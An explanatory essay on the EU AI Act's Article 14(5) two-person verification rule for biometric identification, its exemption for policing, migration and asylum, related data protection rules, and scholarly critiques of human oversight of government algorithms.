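# Human verification of automated public decisions, and the exemptions from it

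## What human verification means in law, and what the exemption says

Human verification means that a person checks a machine's output before an authority acts on it. Tax offices, benefit agencies, police forces and immigration services use software that scores people, flags their files or identifies them by their faces, and lawmakers in several countries have responded by requiring an official to review its output first. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, mention Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa as countries with such requirements, though these are less specific than those in the European Union's AI Act.

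The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sorts AI systems by risk and sets conditions for the riskier ones. Its most demanding rule on human checks, Article 14(5), requires at least two people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. The same paragraph exempts systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. The effect of this exemption depends on how much protection the rule provides and which AI systems it covers.

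### One false match under different checks

Suppose a camera on private property films a burglar. The police take a still from the footage and run it through facial recognition software, which compares the face with a database of people they already know. The software returns the name of a man who spent that night at home. This is a false match: a machine's claim that two records belong to one person when they do not. (The search itself is realistic. The European Commission's *Biometrics*, a web page of examples under the AI Act, includes one like it.)

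If officers drive to the man's address and arrest him without anyone checking the match, the arrest is a solely automated decision, meaning one taken without meaningful human involvement. Meaningful human involvement is review by someone with the authority, information and time to change the outcome, so merely carrying out the arrest does not count.

Suppose an officer then checks the match by comparing the still with the database photograph. She may notice that the ears differ and drop the lead. She may also miss the difference, because the software picked this man out of the whole database for his resemblance to the burglar, so any pair of photographs she is given will look alike. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, adds to the difficulty.

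In a four-eyes review, a second person examines the same case before the decision takes effect, so a colleague now compares the same two photographs before anyone leaves the station. Suppose, for illustration, that each officer alone misses one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same one only once in twenty-five. If they always miss the same false matches, the pair still misses one in five, and the second check only adds delay. This tendency of two checkers to miss the same mistakes is called correlated error. For two equally good checkers, the chance that both miss a false match is p² + r·p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one of them misses it and r is the correlation between their misses. With p at 0.2 and r at 0.5, the pair misses 12% of false matches, compared with 4% if their mistakes were independent.

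Dual sign-off requires two named people to approve a decision, whether or not both examine the evidence. Here a sergeant may approve the arrest because the officer has already signed the form. The file shows two names and two times, just as it would after a four-eyes review, so an auditor who sees only the file cannot tell which process took place.

There is also the sample check, a later review of a selection of cases. It comes too late to help the man in the cell and may not include his case, but it can show how often the software produces matches like his and how often the officers accept them.

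### Article 14(5), clause by clause

This discussion uses the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition consolidated to 27 July 2026. The requirement in Article 14(5), here called the two-person rule, applies only to high-risk systems under point 1(a) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Point 1(a), as reproduced in *Annex III* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that hosts a copy of the Act, covers remote biometric identification systems. These identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. Point 1(a) excludes one-to-one verification, where a machine only confirms that a person is who he or she claims to be, because, according to the institute's *Recital 17*, such systems probably have a minor impact on fundamental rights compared with systems that can process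 large numbers of people without their active involvement.

Whether the two-person rule applies can depend on the person's "active involvement". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation, treat a search with a fingerprint from a crime scene as lacking active involvement, even if the person is present but unconscious. When officers photograph a suspect during formal processing after an arrest and run the photograph against a database, the draft classes the search as not remote because the suspect takes part, though one may doubt how much choice a suspect in custody has about being photographed. The result is odd, because the two-person rule would apply to an image from a camera that recorded a burglary but not to a custody photograph, even though the same software searching the same database could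 return the same wrong name for both. The reasoning also bears on asylum applicants who put their fingers on a scanner for Eurodac, the EU's biometric database for asylum and migration.

For systems in scope, the rule works through the oversight measures that come with the product. Under Article 14(3), the provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the Act's term for the person or body using the system. A provider could therefore design software that blocks further steps until two accounts have confirmed the match, or state in the instructions that a police force must organise two checks.

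Either way, the deployer may take no "action or decision" on the basis of the identification until the check is complete. That phrase is broad enough to cover an arrest and, seemingly, a visit to the man's house. The words "on the basis of" are narrower. A police force that treats the match as a lead and then arrests the man on a witness's word could argue that the arrest was based on the witness's account. The rule also applies only to identifications, so nobody has to verify the result when the software fails to recognise someone who is in the database.

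The central requirement is that at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" the identification. Presumably, verifying a match means looking at the evidence for it and confirming it means committing to an answer, so a supervisor who countersigns without opening the images has confirmed the match but not verified it. On this reading, the clause requires both people to review the evidence, and two signatures alone are not enough. The meaning of "separately" is less clear, and the article does not settle it. It could mean that neither person knows the other's answer, which would help reduce correlated errors, or only that each person does their own check instead of sharing a joint one.

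The article requires verifiers to be natural persons with the necessary "competence, training and authority". It names no qualification, so it does not reserve the task for trained face examiners. The verifiers' authority must at least include the power to reject the match, because confirmation would be meaningless without it.

Recital 73 makes the verification requirement easier to satisfy. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the law's articles but not to override them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 73*, the two people may come from one or more entities and may include the person operating or using the system. So the officer who ran the search can be the first verifier, even though he chose the image and has already seen the result. The requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could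 be enough for the system's logs to record the separate verifications automatically.

The law requires more than two clicks, since the recital still refers to verifications. A log can show that an account holder pressed a button at a certain time, and perhaps how long the images were open, but not whether anyone compared the faces. An authority that relies on logs alone can therefore prove dual sign-off, but not the four-eyes review that the rule's wording requires.

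### The disproportionality exemption

The second subparagraph of Article 14(5), the disproportionality exemption, lifts the requirement for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where Union or national law "considers" it disproportionate. The burglary search in the example falls under law enforcement, so a national parliament could exempt it from the two-person rule.

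The exemption applies only if the requirement has first been deemed disproportionate under Union or national law. On the ordinary meaning of the words, a police chief who finds the second check burdensome cannot invoke the exemption without such a law. The non-binding summary above the article on the European Commission's site makes this less clear by describing an exception for specific law enforcement or border control scenarios. The article names four fields of government but no specific scenarios, and leaves the rest to other laws.

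Neither Article 14(5) nor recital 73 contains a test for disproportionality, and the only justification given is the "specificities" of the four areas. As written, a law that uses the exemption need not give reasons, set an end date, apply only to urgent cases or replace the missing check with another safeguard. It is also unclear how formal the "law" has to be, and whether a ministerial decree would qualify. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission insists that the exception in Article 6(3) be read narrowly because it departs from rules meant to protect fundamental rights. The same argument could be made for Article 14(5). Establishing whether courts and legislators narrow such clauses in practice requires looking at their record as well as the wording.

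If every eligible legislature used the exemption to the full, those still bound would mostly be private users. A broadcaster that uses facial recognition to find public figures in its archive falls within point 1(a), according to the European Commission's examples, and cannot use the exemption. It would need two people to confirm a politician's face before acting on the result, whereas the police might not need anyone under this paragraph to confirm a burglar's face before acting.

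The exemption lifts the requirement of separate verification by at least two people, and Article 14(5) of the Act does not require even one person to verify the result instead. A judge will not necessarily be involved either. Article 26(10) requires police to request authorisation before some searches of recorded material for a suspect, but the draft guidelines exclude the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. Identifying the burglar by face for the first time would normally fall within that exclusion.

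### The general oversight duty, and why asylum tools were never under the two-person rule

The rest of Article 14 still applies after an exemption. Paragraphs 1 to 4 cover every high-risk system, biometric or not. The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with measures that match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Under paragraph 4, the overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any particular situation, and stop the system.

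All of these are things an official must be able to do. The provider has to make it possible for an official to reject an output, "as appropriate and proportionate", but the four paragraphs do not require the official to check a given case before the authority acts. An authority can therefore comply with the general duty and still act on most outputs without an official reading them. The two-person rule, by contrast, applies to each identification.

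Compliance is also hard to establish. Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test it. An auditor can use a checklist to see whether someone has told the overseer about over-reliance, whether she has had training, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but an office can pass even if nobody there ever catches an error. Researchers can also give overseers a system that makes mistakes and count how many they detect and correctly override. This measures what matters under the law, but it takes expertise and money, and the result may not apply to another office or to an updated version of the software. The paper is a position paper with no experiments of its own, so it explains the difficulty but doesn't measure it. It warns that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. That seems fair for paragraphs 1 to 4, though the two-person rule at least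 includes something that can be counted.

These provisions are easiest to confuse in asylum cases. Point 7(c) of Annex III lists systems that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including tools that assess the reliability of evidence. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, another page of examples, includes a system that assesses the plausibility of an applicant's account, one that analyses data from an applicant's phone to validate a travel route, and one that infers a region of origin from recorded speech. All of these systems are high-risk, so the general oversight duty applies to them. The two-person rule does not, because it covers only point 1(a), so the exemption from that rule changes nothing for them. The word "asylum" in the exemption refers to remote biometric identification used in asylum work.

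Some tools used in asylum offices fall outside even the general duty. Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk category if the system performs, for example, only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Transcription or neutral summaries of interviews can qualify. The provider makes that assessment itself, documents it and registers the system. According to the European Commission's draft, a provider cannot turn a high-risk system into a low-risk one simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. The table applies the Commission's examples to both parts of Article 14.

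| System | General duty, Article 14(1) to (4) | Two-person rule, Article 14(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Search of a police database with a face from a burglary camera | Applies | Applies, unless a law lifts it |
| Search of the same database with a photograph taken in custody | Does not apply through point 1(a) | Does not apply |
| Border gate that compares a traveller's face with the passport chip | Does not apply | Does not apply |
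| The same gate, if it also searches a criminal database | Applies | Applies, unless a law lifts it |
| Thermal cameras that detect people crossing a border | Applies | Does not apply |
| Tool that judges the plausibility of an asylum applicant's account | Applies | Does not apply |
| Tool that only transcribes or neutrally summarises the interview | Does not apply, if the provider relies on Article 6(3) | Does not apply |

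### The rules on solely automated decisions

Older data protection law provides a different kind of human check. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in the wording adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and decisions authorised by Union or national law, provided that the law lays down suitable safeguards. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which governs data processing by police and prosecutors, similarly requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and provides appropriate safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention.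 Neither article requires a second person, and whether either applies to a decision depends on the word "solely", and therefore on whether the human involvement was meaningful.

These rules continue to apply alongside the AI Act, because Article 2(7) of the Act, in its 2026 wording, leaves both the GDPR and the directive unaffected. In the burglary example, a national law may use the disproportionality exemption to remove the requirement for two verifiers without adding other safeguards. But if the police then want to arrest someone on the match with no human review at all, Article 11 of the directive requires a law that does provide safeguards. In most serious cases, an exempted authority would therefore still need one person to review the result, under data protection law rather than Article 14 of the AI Act. How strict this requirement is depends partly on how courts interpret "solely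 automated decision".

### When the rules start

No part of Article 14 applies yet. The obligations for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline since updated by its research service, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared.

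The amendment did not change Article 14. Its list of changes skips from Article 11 to Article 17, and the Commission's consolidated edition, which marks amended passages, marks none in Article 14. A new provision does allow the Commission to limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where product safety law already gives equivalent protection. This power covers only AI systems tied to regulated products, not those on the Annex III list, so it affects neither face searches nor asylum tools.

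The Act generally applies to a high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 only if the system's design changes significantly, but providers and public authorities must make systems intended for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that installed face search software in 2026 and does not change its design could run it for almost four years before the two-person rule applies, even in a country that never uses the exemption.

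## The case for two human verifiers and the case for exemptions

The man in the burglary example would want a second officer to look at the photographs before anyone came to his door, but the owner of the burgled house might prefer that officer to be out looking for the burglar. Both wishes are reasonable, and a legislature considering the disproportionality exemption has to choose between them for thousands of cases at once.

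### What a second person could add

A false facial recognition match does more damage than most clerical errors because it looks like strong evidence. The suspect cannot explain why a computer picked his face, and he may spend the night in a cell while officers check his alibi. The officer who ran the search is badly placed to notice the mistake because she chose the image and has been waiting for a name. A colleague with no stake in the case may see that the ears don't match.

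Having two verifiers also helps any later inquiry. If each verifier logs her own answer, the inquiry can ask both what they saw, and neither can claim that the machine decided. This only works if they answer separately, because otherwise each can rely on the other to check carefully.

De Cooman (2024), in *Whose Bias Is It, Anyway?*, makes a similar argument for competition law, which does not involve comparing faces. Competition authorities can screen for cartels with software that searches market data for patterns that real competitors would be unlikely to produce. Officials use a flag to decide where to look next, though it does not prove collusion, and they may then carry out a dawn raid, an unannounced inspection of a company's premises.

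Officials are formally free to ignore the flag, but De Cooman expects them to follow it more often than not. An official who departs from the recommendation has to write a reasoned decision, while one who follows it already has reasons to give. The software is usually right, so overruling it feels risky. People also stop searching once they have a plausible explanation, read new evidence as support for it, and grow reluctant to abandon a case they have worked on for months.

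De Cooman therefore argues that an authority should be able to prove its officials did not rely too heavily on the software, which goes further than the AI Act's aim of keeping overseers aware of automation bias. He proposes a four-eyes principle under which one official must approve both another official's decision and the reasons for it. This definition is loose enough to allow dual sign-off, where the second official approves well-written reasons without opening the data. The French and Belgian systems he uses as models are stricter. In France, an investigation service builds the case and a separate board decides it. Belgium has divided the work in much the same way since 2013, and its board has described its task as checking the accuracy, consistency, completeness and reliability of the investigator's data.

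The European Commission both investigates and fines cartels, and De Cooman does not expect it to separate the two functions. He would assign the second verification to its Hearing Officer, an official outside the investigating team who already protects companies' procedural rights. He wants this check during the investigation, whereas the French and Belgian boards normally receive a case after it ends, when any raid has already happened.

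He concedes that a further review prolongs proceedings, but he thinks the time is well spent. A court can annul a badly reasoned order for a raid, and the Commission then loses the evidence it collected. A police force might reason the same way about an arrest that a court could later find unlawful.

De Cooman's argument is conceptual, and he does not test whether the second reader catches errors. His reader is also more independent than the AI Act requires, because recital 73 allows both verifiers to come from the same office and one of them to be the person who ran the search. Cartel cases last for months, and their targets can usually afford lawyers. An arrest can follow a face match within hours, so a second check is harder to fit in, but the person arrested has fewer other defences.

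### Where the exemption falls

Critics object that the exemption covers policing, migration, border control and asylum, where people are the least able to correct a mistake. *Recital 60* of the EU AI Act itself partly supports this objection, describing people affected by migration, asylum and border systems as often particularly vulnerable and dependent on the authorities' decisions.

Privacy International's *The EU AI Act must protect people on the move* summarises an open letter, signed by more than 190 organisations during the negotiations, that asked for transparency and oversight measures to apply in migration. The outcome disappointed the signatories. In *A dangerous precedent* (2024), a joint statement by campaigners after the European Parliament's final vote, the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition objects that the Act creates a separate legal framework for police, migration and national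 security authorities.

*Automating Authority*, a 2025 report by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, explains how such a framework could work against a person with a complaint. Its summary of the Act's exemptions omits the one in Article 14(5), but several of those it lists would make that one more harmful. Providers register high-risk police and migration systems in a non-public part of the EU database. Police can delay or withhold notice that a system helped make a decision about someone, and national law can restrict the right to an explanation. The man in the burglary example might therefore never learn that software picked him out, and so would not know to ask who verified the match.

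Ibsais (2025), in *AI at the Borders*, a student note in a law journal, argues that the exemptions give refugees a lower tier of protection than EU nationals. Part of his argument is weak. He claims that refugees, unlike EU citizens, lack direct standing before the EU's Court of Justice, but the treaty article he cites opens the court to "any natural or legal person" on the same conditions. He also relies heavily on the Act's exclusion of national security, but that takes a system out of the Act altogether, while the exemptions lift only one requirement. His practical point still holds, because someone who has just arrived, may not speak the language and faces a transfer to another country has little chance of contesting a match, whatever the treaty allows.

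Supporters of exemptions can reply that vulnerable people are often the ones the police are trying to find. The Act allows live face recognition in public places to search for missing people and for victims of abduction or trafficking, and the parents of a missing child would not want the police to wait for a second person to verify a match. The rest of the Act and data protection law still apply when the exemption is used. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions as ban on high-risk AI systems*, a trade press article from January 2025, reports that experts disagree about the effect of the Act's exemptions. The Dutch digital rights lawyer Anton Ekker is among those who expect little practical effect, while others expect the largest effects on vulnerable people, who have little power to complain.

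### What governments asked for

The reporting on governments' demands mostly concerns another part of the Act, the ban on live biometric identification by police in public places. According to Biometric Update, which draws on an investigation by Investigate Europe and the EU Observer, France led a campaign to let police and border agencies bypass that ban. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the campaign. Ibsais quotes minutes, obtained by Investigate Europe, in which France's representative told the other ambassadors in November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs".

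Germany's reported demand comes closer to Article 14(5), because it concerned the same four fields that the exemption covers. *The Council's general approach on the AI Act provides for wide-ranging exemptions*, a critique that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reposted, cites a Tagesspiegel Background report that Germany wanted looser requirements in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. The critique argues that standards there should be particularly high, because the people affected have less means to defend themselves. By October 2022, the compromise text in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws, already exempted these fields from some transparency rules. In December, the Council's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) described the governments' common position as a "delicate balance" that would boost innovation.

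Police officers lobbied as well. Statewatch quotes a document that credits the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers, with "important changes" to the Council's position on remote biometrics, fingerprinting and exceptions for law enforcement. Lobbyists tend to claim success, so the document is better evidence that the group lobbied than that it influenced the Council.

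The Council of the EU sometimes paired concessions with safeguards. For tests of AI systems in real-world conditions, a later Council note made the register for police and migration systems non-public, but it also limited tests to six months and required official approval, which could be tacit after 45 days. Article 14(5) contains no safeguard to make up for the missing verifier.

Neither the reporting nor these documents explain why any government wanted to lift the two-person rule in particular. A government would probably defend the clause on practical grounds.

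### The practical grounds and the replies

The most obvious of these is volume. Suppose a border service receives 10,000 matches a day and a careful comparison takes three minutes. Checking every match a second time would take 500 hours a day, so the service would have to take more than sixty officers from interviews or patrols. Ibsais anticipates this argument and answers that there is no systematic link between refugees and security threats. That may be true, but the service has to process every match whether or not the people involved are dangerous.

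The rule already excludes most of the volume of checks, because it does not cover gates that compare a traveller with his own passport or searches that return no match. It usually adds only one person, because the operator can be the first verifier. High volume also strengthens the case for verification, since a service that runs ten times as many searches will, other things being equal, wrongly identify ten times as many people.

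Urgency is harder to dismiss. If a station camera appears to recognise a man who has threatened to attack a train, nobody wants the officer to have to find a colleague before acting. But the Act deals with urgency more carefully elsewhere. As Statewatch explains, police who urgently need live face recognition may start without the usual authorisation if they request it within 24 hours, and they must stop and delete the results if it is refused. A law could similarly let one officer act on an urgent match at night and require a colleague to repeat the check in the morning. The disproportionality exemption has no such limit, so lawmakers could use it to drop the second check for a burglary that happened a year ago. Statewatch distrusts even the narrow urgency clauses because it thinks someone will almost certainly use any exception that exists.

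Trained staff are also scarce. A small police force may have only one person qualified to verify a match, and if the second verifier is whoever happens to be on duty, the force pays for a check that adds little. Recital 73 allows the two verifiers to work for different bodies, so several forces could share a central team that receives the images electronically. This would cost money, but the legislature that would call the second check disproportionate usually also sets the budget that makes trained staff scarce.

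Governments can also argue that good software seldom errs, so most second checks would only confirm correct results. But even a low error rate can produce several false matches in a large search. If a system confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons, searching a database of five million people for someone who is not in it will produce five false matches on average, because the search involves five million comparisons. Accuracy also discourages checking, because an official who has seen the software succeed a hundred times has little reason to look hard at the next result. This is part of De Cooman's explanation of automation bias.

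Finally, the match comes at the start of a procedure, so a prosecutor, a judge or an appeal body may look at the case later, and a defence lawyer can challenge the identification. These safeguards work best for someone who knows about the match and can stay in the country to contest it. They also come late. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, quoted in Biometric Update, says that regulation and oversight mostly take effect after a violation. Statewatch says the authorities meant to supervise these systems are short of money, citing a 2021 study in which 80% of national data protection authorities lacked the funds for their statutory tasks.

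### One hundred false matches

To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose software produces 100 false matches and each checker misses one in five, as in the burglary example. With one checker, the police act on 20 false matches. A second checker reduces that to 4 if her errors are independent of the first checker's, but only to 14 if she repeats 70% of the first checker's misses.

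The second checker is equally skilled in both cases, missing 20 of the original 100. In the correlated case, her colleague also missed 14 of those 20 and had already caught the other 6. Her work saves 16 people from a wrongful visit or arrest if her errors are independent of her colleague's, and 6 if they are correlated.

Checkers also reject some correct matches. Suppose each wrongly rejects 10% of true matches. If both must confirm a match and their errors are independent, 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of true matches survive, so 19% are lost, compared with 10% under a single checker. If the second checker instead repeats 70% of the first one's wrong rejections, the loss is 13%. Correlation therefore reduces the number of true matches lost to the second check as well as its benefit, and if the second checker always agrees with the first, the second check takes time without changing any result.

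| Who checks | False matches acted on, of 100 | True matches lost, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 20 | 10 |
| Two people, independent errors, both must confirm | 4 | 19 |
| Two people, the second repeats 70% of the first one's errors, both must confirm | 14 | 13 |
| Three people, independent errors, any two must confirm | 10.4 | 2.8 |

The last row assumes that a third person decides when the first two disagree. With these numbers, that arrangement makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single checker. Article 14(5) seems to allow it, because it requires confirmation by "at least two" people and does not make one refusal final. But an authority would need to fix the number of checkers in advance, because if it could keep adding checkers until two confirmed a match, most of its matches would pass.

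The drawbacks of the second check also depend on how many of the software's matches are true. If 900 out of 1,000 are true, the first checker confirms 810 of these along with 20 false ones, leaving the second checker 830 comparisons. With independent errors, she stops 16 wrongful actions and wrongly rejects 81 true matches, about five for every person she protects. With correlated errors, she stops 6 and rejects 27, a similar ratio, but she makes about 138 comparisons for each person she protects, instead of 52.

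Suppose next that the software improves until only 10 of its 1,000 matches are false. If errors are independent, the second checker then rejects about 56 true matches for each wrongful action she stops. This is the most persuasive form of the government's accuracy argument, but it depends on wrong rejections being final. A third checker would reinstate most of the true matches that were rejected.

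### Who decides what is disproportionate

How many correct matches it is acceptable to lose to prevent one wrongful arrest depends on the stakes, and no formula can settle it. If the match concerns a stolen bicycle, losing five leads to keep one innocent man out of a cell seems justified. If it concerns someone about to kill people, it may not be. In asylum, a false match can attach a stranger's history to an applicant, and a missed one can leave the authority unaware of an earlier application. A law that lifts the two-person rule for all four fields treats all these cases the same way.

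An authority can reduce correlated errors. De Cooman treats it as a defect of human judgement that officials are swayed by different grounds, so that the outcome of a case depends on who handles it. This variety is useful in a second check, because two people who look for different things are less likely to miss the same false match. Two officers with the same training, who see the same pair of images beside the same high score from the software, are more likely to make the same mistake. If the second officer also knows that the first has said yes, her check may add almost nothing. An authority can easily hide the first answer and the score from her, and it should probably try this before it concludes that a second check is not worthwhile.

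Lawmakers make the final judgement. Irina Orssich of the EU's AI Office, which coordinates the Act's application, told a meeting that member states may adopt stricter rules than the Act's but not more relaxed ones, Biometric Update reported. Article 14(5) is an exception, since it expressly lets national law remove a requirement. In many countries, the ministry that runs the police will draft that law after hearing from the police, while asylum applicants have no vote.

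A legislature that wants to base its decision on evidence needs to know how many false matches the first checker misses and how many of those an independent colleague would catch. It can find out most directly by running both checks for a while and comparing the results. A state that lifts the two-person rule before its police have applied it will have no such figures of its own.

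## The case for controlling the institution instead of relying on individual reviewers

Supporters of a second verifier and supporters of exemptions both focus on the point when an officer compares two photographs. On a third view, the police force's decision to use the software, made months earlier, matters more, and nobody asks the force at that stage to show that its officers can recognise a false match.

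Green (2022) sets out this view in detail in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output, which is roughly human verification. He thinks governments should stop treating it as their main safeguard.

### What 41 policies ask of the reviewer

Green collected 41 documents that tell officials how to work with algorithms. They were 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on American tools that score defendants or families for risk. He sorted them by the principle each relies on.

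Twenty laws and bills restrict decisions based "solely" on automated processing, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. In criminal justice and child protection, an official usually makes the final decision already, so these rules don't cover many of the tools that people protest against. An agency can also avoid the rules by adding someone who approves everything. Many of the twenty let people request a human review afterwards, but by then the decision may have harmed them, and they may not know they can request one.

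Another fourteen documents, including all ten on risk scores, emphasise discretion, the official's freedom to depart from the output. Green replies that people use this freedom badly, accepting wrong advice and rejecting good advice. American judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, which has raised detention rates. He reports an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child protection staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

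The other seven documents call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines it precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the tool, understand how it works, and weigh all the evidence instead of depending on the output. Green points out that most reviewers in high-stakes settings can already disagree with the tool, and that this has not helped much. Explaining how a tool works can make people trust its wrong outputs more, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

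Green ran no experiments, and much of the research he cites concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which is a different task from comparing two faces. None of his three groups consists of rules that require two reviewers, so his survey doesn't show how many errors an independent colleague would catch, although it makes it hard to assume that she would catch most of them.

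### How a weak check protects a bad tool

Green also objects that human review can do harm even when it catches no errors, because it reassures people. Legislators who would never let a flawed tool decide alone may accept it if an official reviews its decisions.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of rearrest, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this, because there is no reason to use scores unless they improve sentences, which requires changing some of them. This slightly overstates the conflict, since scores can make no difference to one sentence and still change others. But he is right that the court answered doubts about the tool's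 accuracy by citing the judge's discretion, without considering whether judges can spot the tool's mistakes.

The check also affects who takes the blame. An agency can praise its algorithm for outperforming people and, when something goes wrong, blame the person who was supposed to supervise it. After officers in Detroit arrested a man on a false match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and said that facial recognition had not failed. Under a two-person rule, he could have blamed both officers. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to put the system into use.

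However, good records could work against the chief. If they show that officers across the force miss one false match in five, the chief would find it hard to put the whole blame on the two who missed this one.

### Green's two stages

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing and get approval for it from the public or a democratically accountable body before using it in high-stakes decisions.

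The written justification first addresses whether the use is acceptable at all. Green thinks some uses, including police facial recognition, are so unjust that no improvement in accuracy could make them acceptable. For other tools, the agency has to consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the tool is, given what is at stake. A trustworthy tool has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and outsiders can examine its code and training data.

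Green would let a trustworthy tool do most or all of the work when a decision needs little discretion, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. He would have people decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy. He would also leave mixed cases to people, unless research shows that the tool helps them decide better.

Whether two photographs show the same man is a question of fact that takes little discretion to answer. Without Green's ban on police facial recognition, his scheme could therefore let very accurate software identify suspects with hardly any human checking. Judging whether an asylum applicant's account is plausible takes far more discretion, so officials would need strong evidence before using a tool for it. The AI Act does nearly the opposite. It applies its strictest human check to the face match and only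 the general oversight duty to the plausibility tool.

The agency must also produce evidence about the people who will work with the tool. Green suggests quick, cheap experiments with members of the public to find out where people and the tool work poorly together, followed by laboratory tests with practitioners. The agency should adopt the tool only if these tests suggest that it improves decisions and that reviewers can do what the agency expects of them. It also needs a plan for monitoring reviewers after adoption, for instance by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

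For the approval stage, Green borrows from existing procedures. Under a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a city department that wants to use surveillance technology must publish a report on it, and the council discusses the report at a public meeting before voting. State and federal agencies could follow the procedure for American regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how its final rule responds to them.

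Green admits that nobody yet knows how to make public participation in such decisions robust. Elected bodies can also approve bad tools. A parliament that lifts the two-person rule gives a kind of democratic approval, even if it votes without evidence about how well a single verifier performs.

### Repairing the review

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, concedes much of Green's criticism in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It rejects the assumption that a human can make up for a defective system, and it warns agencies against using reviewers as scapegoats. But it still thinks human review can work under the right conditions, most of which are the employer's responsibility.

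Reviewers need the authority to override the system and must be able to use it without fearing for their jobs. They also need expertise in the subject and enough information and time to judge the output. Advisers in Polish job centres, for example, could formally override a profiling tool, but they had heavy workloads, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Reviewers' training should include examples of the system's failures, because people who have seen a system fail are less inclined to trust it blindly. Reviewers also need what the EDPS calls "fitting intentions", meaning that they are trying to protect the people affected and not just to meet a target.

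The EDPS also recommends four-eyes review for critical decisions and describes two versions. In the sequential version, a second person reviews the first person's decision, which suits work that leaves time for reflection. In the parallel version, two people judge the case at the same time without knowing each other's answers, so neither can influence the other. The parallel version would satisfy even the strictest reading of "separately" in Article 14(5).

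*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. Real-time overseers check single outputs as they appear. Systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned, while compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. In the burglary example, the officer comparing the photographs works in the real-time layer. She cannot know that one old camera produces half of the force's false matches, but an analyst in the systemic layer could discover this and exclude that camera's images.

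The framework also breaks a reviewer's task into steps that can fail separately. The evidence has to be available to her, so the still must be sharp enough to show the man's ears. She has to notice that they differ from those in the database photograph and understand that the difference matters more than the software's high score. Finally, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to reject the match, and rejecting it has to be practical in the time she has. More training will not help if the still is too blurred to show the ears.

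Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two designated overseers, and the two-person rule carries the same risk. The exercise shows that the template can expose gaps in a plan, but not that an office using it would stop more false matches, because the authors filled it in themselves and did not measure errors. They also warn that people who rely on AI get less practice and may lose the expertise they need to oversee it.

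### Why a completed checklist is not evidence

An authority could turn these conditions into a checklist and meet every item, but its officers could still miss false matches. The list also has no natural end, as Langer and colleagues observe, because an auditor could always ask for another skill or a shorter shift.

The duty concerning automation bias has a similar weakness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, doubt that focusing on providers adequately addresses how design and context cause the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual but cannot control how many cases a police force gives each officer.

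The rate at which reviewers agree with a tool also doesn't show how well they check it. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Perfect reviewers would have agreed that often if 95% of the recommendations were right, but if only 80% were right, the officers let many errors through.

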